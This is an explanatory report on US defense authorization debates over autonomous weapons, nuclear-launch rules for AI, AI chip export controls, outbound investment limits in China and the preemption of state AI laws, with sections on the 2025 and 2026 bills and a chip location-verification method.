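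In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, the only Republican of the four, proposed a bill to ban federal spending on any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. The bill did not become law, but Congress adopted a milder version in section 1638 of the FY2025 act. The section declares it US policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. This statement of policy does not prohibit anything, but later sponsors can start from wording that both parties have accepted.

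On conventional weapons, Congress asked for more information each year:

- **FY2024, section 251:** the Pentagon must brief the defense committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 and explain the reasons.
- **FY2025, section 1066:** it must report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, including any that received a waiver.
- **FY2026, section 1061:** it must notify the committees in writing within 30 days of each waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex.

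The later rules cover gaps in the earlier ones. Under the FY2024 rule, Congress would learn nothing if the Pentagon left the directive alone and approved many more weapons under it. The FY2025 report covers approvals, but legislators might learn of a waiver many months late. Section 1061 shortens that delay. It doesn't require an update if the Pentagon extends a waiver beyond its expected end date, and Basumallik and colleagues suggest adding that requirement. None of the three rules limits which weapons the Pentagon can build.

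### Why the Senate wrote a rule of conduct in 2026

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) traces the change to senators' unease about the Trump administration's AI policies. On January 9, Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon took coercive measures against the company in February and March. The June 5 memorandum then required Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. This showed senators who had relied on the directive how easily a president could have it rewritten.

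The 90 days ended on September 3, 2026, and it is unclear from public reporting whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. If it has, the FY2024 rule entitles the committees, but not the public, to a briefing. The scope of the rewrite was also in dispute. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means and that the existing definitions need only an update.

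The Senate committee finished its bill on June 10, five days after the memorandum. According to Liang, section 1647 largely follows a bill that Jack Reed, the committee's ranking member, and Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on defense appropriations, had introduced on June 8. It also takes substantial parts from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. The Republican majority accepted the text into the committee's base draft. Staff had probably been working on the provision before June 8, because two days is very little time to negotiate one this long.

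Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) presented the measure as Kelly's. He has a good claim to that phrase and to part of the text, but Liang's account gives Reed and Coons the larger share of the credit. Kelly then voted against the whole defense bill because of its cost and the war with Iran.

Section 1647 would add a section to title 10 making it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable, with appropriate human oversight. The Pentagon would have to review each autonomous weapon before development and again before use, test it under realistic conditions, and keep records that let investigators reconstruct how it chose a target. Approvals would last three years and extend to close variants. A central repository modeled on aviation safety reporting would collect failures and near misses.

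Liang describes this as codifying the existing review, but the U.S. Senate text would also reduce the number of officials who must approve a weapon. The directive requires three officials to agree at each stage. Under section 1647, the under secretary for research and engineering, or someone else the secretary designates, could decide after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The under secretary for policy, who now takes part in both reviews, would have no guaranteed role.

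The bill would also forbid the use of AI "for the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", whereas the FY2025 act had only a statement on the subject. Section 1653, a companion provision, would require rules that keep a human chain of command for every use of force. Part of that section depends on Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive", so the Pentagon could change what that part requires by rewriting the directive.

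### The House text and the stricter Senate bills

The House asks for much less. Section 1524 of the committee-approved version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would give the Pentagon a year to update its policies on autonomous systems, including Directive 3000.09, compared with 90 days under the memorandum. The new policy would need procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force, but the department would make most of the other choices.

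Several Democratic senators wanted stricter rules. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced on June 2, would ban AI from choosing nuclear targets or launching nuclear weapons, and would ban most autonomous weapons. Liang notes that Elissa Slotkin of Michigan and Adam Schiff of California had their own bills, and that the committee text has less specific protections against domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals.

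The surveillance clause in section 1647 is weak. It forbids using AI to track people in the United States but exempts activities that comply with existing law. A later subsection limits the whole section to lethal autonomous weapons and AI that supports lethal targeting, so the ban, read literally, would not cover a system that only monitors people.

Gillibrand seems to have had more success with incident reporting. Her bill would make leading AI contractors report security incidents to the Pentagon, the most serious kinds within 72 hours. Section 1634 of the committee's bill sets the same deadline for acute risks and repeats parts of her definitions almost word for word. Her text was public eight days before the committee finished, so its staff probably used her bill or a shared draft.

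### One test case

Suppose a commander launches a drone that flies to a set area, searches for tanks and attacks any it finds without further human approval.

| Text | Would it be legal? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Yes | Two rounds of senior approval, unless the deputy secretary waives them |
| Senate committee bill | Probably | Review, testing and "appropriate" human judgment |
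| House bill | Probably | Whatever the updated Pentagon policy requires |
| Gillibrand's bill | No | Congress could approve the system by a special resolution |

This drone fits the U.S. Senate committee's definition of an autonomous weapon almost exactly, since it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" once someone activates it. The bill regulates such weapons without banning them. The drone's design would have to keep it within the time and area the commander intended, or make it stop or ask for instructions. It would also need a way for people to intervene, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design".

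The bill forbids lethal force by an autonomous weapon without appropriate levels of human judgment. It defines those levels by how dangerous the weapon is and doesn't specify how much a person must decide at either level. Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk to people if they fail, and Level 2 covers weapons that pose a moderate or high risk.

Two other passages could change the answer in opposite directions. One requires personnel to "consistently monitor" deployed AI-enabled weapons and operators to have a means of shutting down a weapon that misbehaves, without the softer wording about practicability. If lawyers read it strictly, the drone could not operate after an enemy jammed its radio link, which is when autonomy is most useful. Under the other, a weapon is not autonomous solely because it uses terminal guidance to track a "target class" that a person chose before launch.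 The Pentagon could argue that "tanks" is such a class and that the drone needs no review. Negotiators who want the section to cover weapons like this one should clarify that exclusion first.

Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill would make the drone illegal because it chooses among targets on its own. The bill would still allow a homing missile if an operator had selected the target or a specific group of targets. It would also allow a supervised system that defends a crewed ship by shooting down incoming missiles. For any other system, the secretary would have to explain to the Armed Services Committees why existing weapons couldn't do the job. Congress would then have to pass a joint resolution naming the system, and the permission would expire after three years.

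### Binding law or Pentagon discretion

The best argument for a statute is that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without asking Congress, as Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University, told Small Wars Journal. The June 5 memorandum supports his point about revision. A statute would also give contractors more certainty. Anthropic tried to set limits by contract partly because no law set them, and another company might accept terms that Anthropic refused.

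Defenders of Pentagon discretion reply that the technology changes faster than Congress can amend a law, and that an enemy may not wait for American reviews. In a January memo, Hegseth told the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't fully do what its users intend. A badly worded definition also does more damage in law than in a directive, because the Pentagon can correct a directive in weeks.

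The Senate committee met some of these objections. Its text exempts mines and several kinds of defensive weapon, and one clause preserves rapid deployment of AI in a crisis or war. The same clause describes the section as temporary "until the governed technologies mature", but the committee gave no end date. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that the rules expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to revisit them. They also recommend keeping some power to waive the rules. Section 1647 doesn't address the directive's waiver process, so it is unclear whether waivers would survive.

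Only a statute can stop the next secretary from dropping the rules, and an expiry date and a narrow waiver with prompt notice would address most of the arguments for leaving the Pentagon discretion. The rules' practical effect depends on testing, which Section 1647 assigns to the department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Liang reports that the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

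## Chip exports, investment in China and state AI laws: which riders survive

The Armed Services Committees can settle most rules for the Pentagon's own AI between themselves. Export controls, investment limits and state AI laws fall under other committees, and they affect large companies that can afford to fight over them. Lawmakers tried to add three riders on these subjects to the FY2026 act and succeeded with one.

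| Rider | Senate bill | House bill | White House | Result, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Included | Absent | Lobbied against it | Left out |
| Outbound investment limits | Included | Absent | Had promised to consider tighter limits | Enacted as the COINS Act |
| Preemption of state AI laws | Absent | Absent | Pushed for it | Left out |

### The GAIN AI Act

Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat and the senior member of her party on the Senate Banking Committee, sponsored the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act. Its premise was that American buyers waited months for AI chips while chipmakers sold the same chips to China. The amendment text in the Congressional Record would have made exporters of advanced chips get a license, except for sales to countries on three existing Commerce Department lists.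 For a sale to an arms-embargoed country or a "country of concern", the exporter also had to certify that:

- it had announced the sale, with price and quantity, given US buyers at least 15 business days to ask for the chips on the same terms, and served them first
- it had no backlog of US orders for that chip or a comparable one, and could not foresee that the export would cause a backlog or take production capacity from US customers
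- it was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms

Without the certificate, the Commerce Department would have had to refuse the license. A country of concern was one that hosts, or intends to host, a military or intelligence facility of a country under an arms embargo. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* put the number of countries facing the certification rule at about two dozen.

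The definition of an advanced chip included chips well below the best models. One threshold was a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second, which would have covered Nvidia's H20. That chip has a bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second, and Nvidia had designed it for China to stay under existing limits on processing power. Other thresholds seem low enough to cover some high-end gaming cards.

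Roger Wicker put the text into his manager's amendment, and the Senate passed its bill 77-20 on October 9, 2025. Baker Botts' *“America First” for AI Chips* describes the same first-refusal and backlog conditions in the version that passed. The vote is weak evidence of how many senators wanted the measure, because it was part of a package of amendments that Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* called noncontroversial. The House had already passed its own bill without it.

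Microsoft and Amazon supported GAIN, which would have put them ahead of Chinese rivals in the queue for chips. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also supported it. In *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, MacKenzie presented the group's case as urgent because Nvidia was developing the B30A, a chip for China that would outperform both the H20 and the older H100.

Nvidia said at an industry forum that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill would restrict competition in any industry using mainstream chips, Gizmodo reported. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, expressed "serious concerns" to the four party leaders in Congress in its *SIA Letter re GAIN AI Act 9.5.25* (2025). CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* compared the measure to the Biden administration's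 "diffusion rule" on chip exports, which the Trump administration had rescinded before companies had to comply.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, urged Senate Republicans to drop the GAIN AI Act. According to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), the administration thought the act would undermine its strategy of flooding world markets with American chips and conflict with recent deals on sales to China. Sacks argued that China was quickly reducing its reliance on US chips and that tight controls could let Huawei take over the market.

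Nvidia's argument that no shortage existed was weaker than it sounded. If no American customer was waiting, the company could have signed the certificate, accepting a few weeks' delay and some disclosure of prices. Its better argument was that the amendment didn't define a backlog or a "comparable" chip. Makers of chips with long lead times nearly always have unfilled orders, and the amendment left the Commerce Department to work out how to measure a backlog. Depending on the administration, the same text could have been a formality or close to a ban.

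House and Senate negotiators removed GAIN during their talks, so no member had to vote against it. TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* called the removal a major win for Nvidia and said the White House had also lobbied against the provision. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, visited the Capitol on December 3, 2025, and negotiators published the final text on December 7. On December 8, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20.

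### Why the investment limits survived

The outbound investment limits were also only in the Senate text at first. John Cornyn had worked on the idea since 2021, first with Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and in 2025 with Catherine Cortez Masto. Their FIGHT China Act, which Andy Barr of Kentucky sponsored in the House, would have restricted American investment in Chinese AI, quantum computing, hypersonic weapons and other military technologies. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* reported during the final week of negotiation that GAIN would probably be left out and Cornyn's measure would probably be included. Congress enacted a version of Cornyn's measure as the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act.

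The act gives a permanent legal basis to a Treasury program that President Biden ordered in 2023 and that took effect in January 2025. Under its rules, Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that develops AI for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, or that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The limit is 10²⁴ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Investors must notify the Treasury about less powerful systems if they are trained with more than 10²³ operations or have certain uses, such as hacking or robot control. The COINS Act extends the program to high-performance computing and hypersonic systems, and to Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro.

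Congress gave the Treasury 450 days to write new regulations, which puts the deadline in mid-March 2027. The January 2025 rules stay in force until the new ones replace them, so the act changed little for investors on the day Trump signed it.

The White House's attitude fits the different outcomes better than several other explanations. It lobbied against GAIN, whereas a presidential memorandum of February 2025 had promised to consider new or expanded limits on investment in Chinese technology, including AI. The other explanations fail because both measures had sponsors from both parties, both were aimed at China, and neither had a counterpart in the House bill.

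GAIN also faced stronger opposition than the investment provision, because it threatened a market that one very rich company badly wanted. American investors were already subject to the Treasury's rules, and a statute gave them more certainty with little extra burden.

In July 2023 the Senate voted 91-6 to add an earlier version of Cornyn's measure, which required only notification, to the FY2024 bill. Negotiators dropped it, largely because Patrick McHenry, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, preferred sanctions on named companies. McHenry left Congress in January 2025. The White House's position probably mattered most in 2025, but Cornyn might have lost again if McHenry had stayed.

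### Preemption of state AI laws

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws on a subject by passing a federal one. AI companies and their allies wanted it to preempt state AI laws because they faced a growing number of different state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99-1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise revived the idea in mid-November, when he said Republican leaders were considering adding it to the defense bill. Trump publicly called for a single federal standard, either in that bill or in a separate one. Sacks and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, also favored preemption.

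Most Democrats opposed preempting state AI laws, as did Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general also wrote to Congress against it. Their main complaint was that Congress would cancel state protections, for example against deepfakes and harm to children, without creating federal ones to replace them.

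On December 2, Scalise gave up on putting preemption in the defense bill, saying that the bill wasn't the best place for it and that leaders would look for another. He very likely lacked the votes, though he didn't say so. The defense bill needs 60 votes to advance in the Senate, and preemption could have turned many Democrats and some Republicans against it. The proposal's late arrival also hurt its chances, since neither chamber's bill had any preemption wording for negotiators to narrow or trade.

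Trump, whose opposition had helped sink GAIN, could not get preemption through Congress. On December 11, 2025, he instead signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. The order also put some federal broadband money at risk for states with such laws and directed Trump's advisers to draft a preemption bill. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration still needed to win in court or persuade Congress.

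### The chip bills return

Banks and his allies returned in 2026 with a larger package. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* an effort to add three export control measures to the defense bill. Wicker accepted the chip bills for the Senate manager's amendment, but the Senate never voted on the amendment. The measures therefore entered the negotiation with a weaker formal position on the Senate side than GAIN had held a year earlier.

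*Congress Moves Toward Tightening Curbs on AI Chip Sales to China* (2026), published in Arabic by the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah, gives the fullest account of the negotiated versions. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) adds the 30-day and 150-day periods in the table below. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after the H200.

| Bill | Lead senator | Main effect |
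|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Banks | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips; restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad |
| MATCH Act | Pete Ricketts, Nebraska Republican | Gives allies 150 days to match US controls on chipmaking equipment, after which US controls would apply to their companies |
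| Chip Security Act | Tom Cotton, Arkansas Republican | Makes the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |

These bills had more backers than the table suggests. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced an AI Overwatch Act in the House in December 2025. Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, backed the wording on remote use. Chuck Schumer, Jim Risch of Idaho and Andy Kim of New Jersey introduced the MATCH Act with Ricketts. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) noted that Mast's committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act 42-0 in March 2026. That vote gave Cotton's bill support in the House, which GAIN had lacked.

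The MATCH Act changed most in the talks. Its main targets are ASML of the Netherlands, whose machines print circuit patterns on silicon, and Tokyo Electron of Japan. An earlier version would have stopped such companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the new one allows this with American permission. The Dutch government had objected on ASML's behalf. ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China, so it has more to lose than Nvidia, which has stopped selling the H200 there and told investors to expect no revenue from the country.

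### What location checks can detect

The Chip Security Act allows several ways to verify a chip's location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) lists inspections of data centers, written assurances from companies and location signals from the chips. Inspectors can see the hardware, but only on the day they visit. Written assurances are easy to obtain and catch careless exporters, but smugglers will give false ones.

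In the signal method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key in its hardware and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometers from the server for each millisecond of round-trip time.

If an exporter declares that a chip is in southern Malaysia, a server in Singapore can test the claim by timing the chip's reply. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 45 milliseconds to answer over fiber. A reply in 5 milliseconds means the chip is within 500 kilometers of the server and can't be in Beijing.

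A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because a congested network can delay a signal from a neighboring building. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is near where it should be, but it can't prove by itself that the chip is in China. If a smuggler keeps a chip offline, officials know only that it has stopped responding and needs an inspection. Timing is also too coarse to distinguish places on either side of a border, such as Hong Kong and Shenzhen. Someone who extracted the secret key could respond from another location, and chips sold before the rule might be unable to take part.

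Even a perfect location check would miss a Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data center, since those chips are where the exporter said they would be. The AI Overwatch Act's section on remote use addresses this gap. A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would also address it by letting the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting such computing power, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

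The chipmakers' trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist who cosponsored the House bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him the opposite in technical discussions. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to reporters' request to confirm his account. Nvidia's own products are better evidence that tracking is feasible. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia can evidently do some tracking, although software that works for cooperative customers may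 not stop a determined smuggler.

Industry groups also object that tracking would damage trust in American products. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a letter in September asking congressional leaders to keep Cotton's bill out of the NDAA. The council argued that even the impression of growing government control over American technology does harm. The concern has some basis, since Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in the H20. But a location check doesn't require the power to switch a chip off, and Congress could answer much of the objection by forbidding that power in the bill.

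### The December 2026 agreement

The politics shifted in November, as officials suspected that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia partner, had helped China obtain restricted chips. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on November 12 that Congress was developing a consensus on limiting exports.

Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave his approval on December 3. Export controls fall under his committee, so he could have held up the package. Al-Eqtisadiah, citing people familiar with the talks, reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills with minor changes and that Scott's was the last approval they needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), relaying Politico, confirms that he endorsed the measures for the first time that day, but not that every other leader had signed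 off.

Huang testified before Scott's committee the same day. He acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, and said the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose GAIN. Huang said he didn't know the details of the bill.

The White House's position is less clear. In September a spokesperson defended Trump's record on export controls against Democratic criticism, and Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips. That removes one likely objection to the AI Overwatch Act, but the White House could still object to the powers the bill would give Congress over other sales.

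Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants its military spending (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). That is probably too strong, since Trump vetoed the FY2021 act. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, estimated up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the chip measures pass. The measures depend on the NDAA, which had no agreed route through the Senate when Scott gave his approval.

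Reports of the early December agreement mention the three chip bills but no preemption clause. A late attempt is still possible, since party leaders made the 2025 proposal after both chambers had passed their bills. A proposed antitrust exemption would let competing AI companies coordinate in ways that could otherwise bring lawsuits. This might help them share warnings about dangerous models, but it might also help them shut out smaller rivals. The House and Senate Judiciary Committees have jurisdiction over antitrust law, so their chairs could object to the exemption, just as Scott could have objected to the chip bills.
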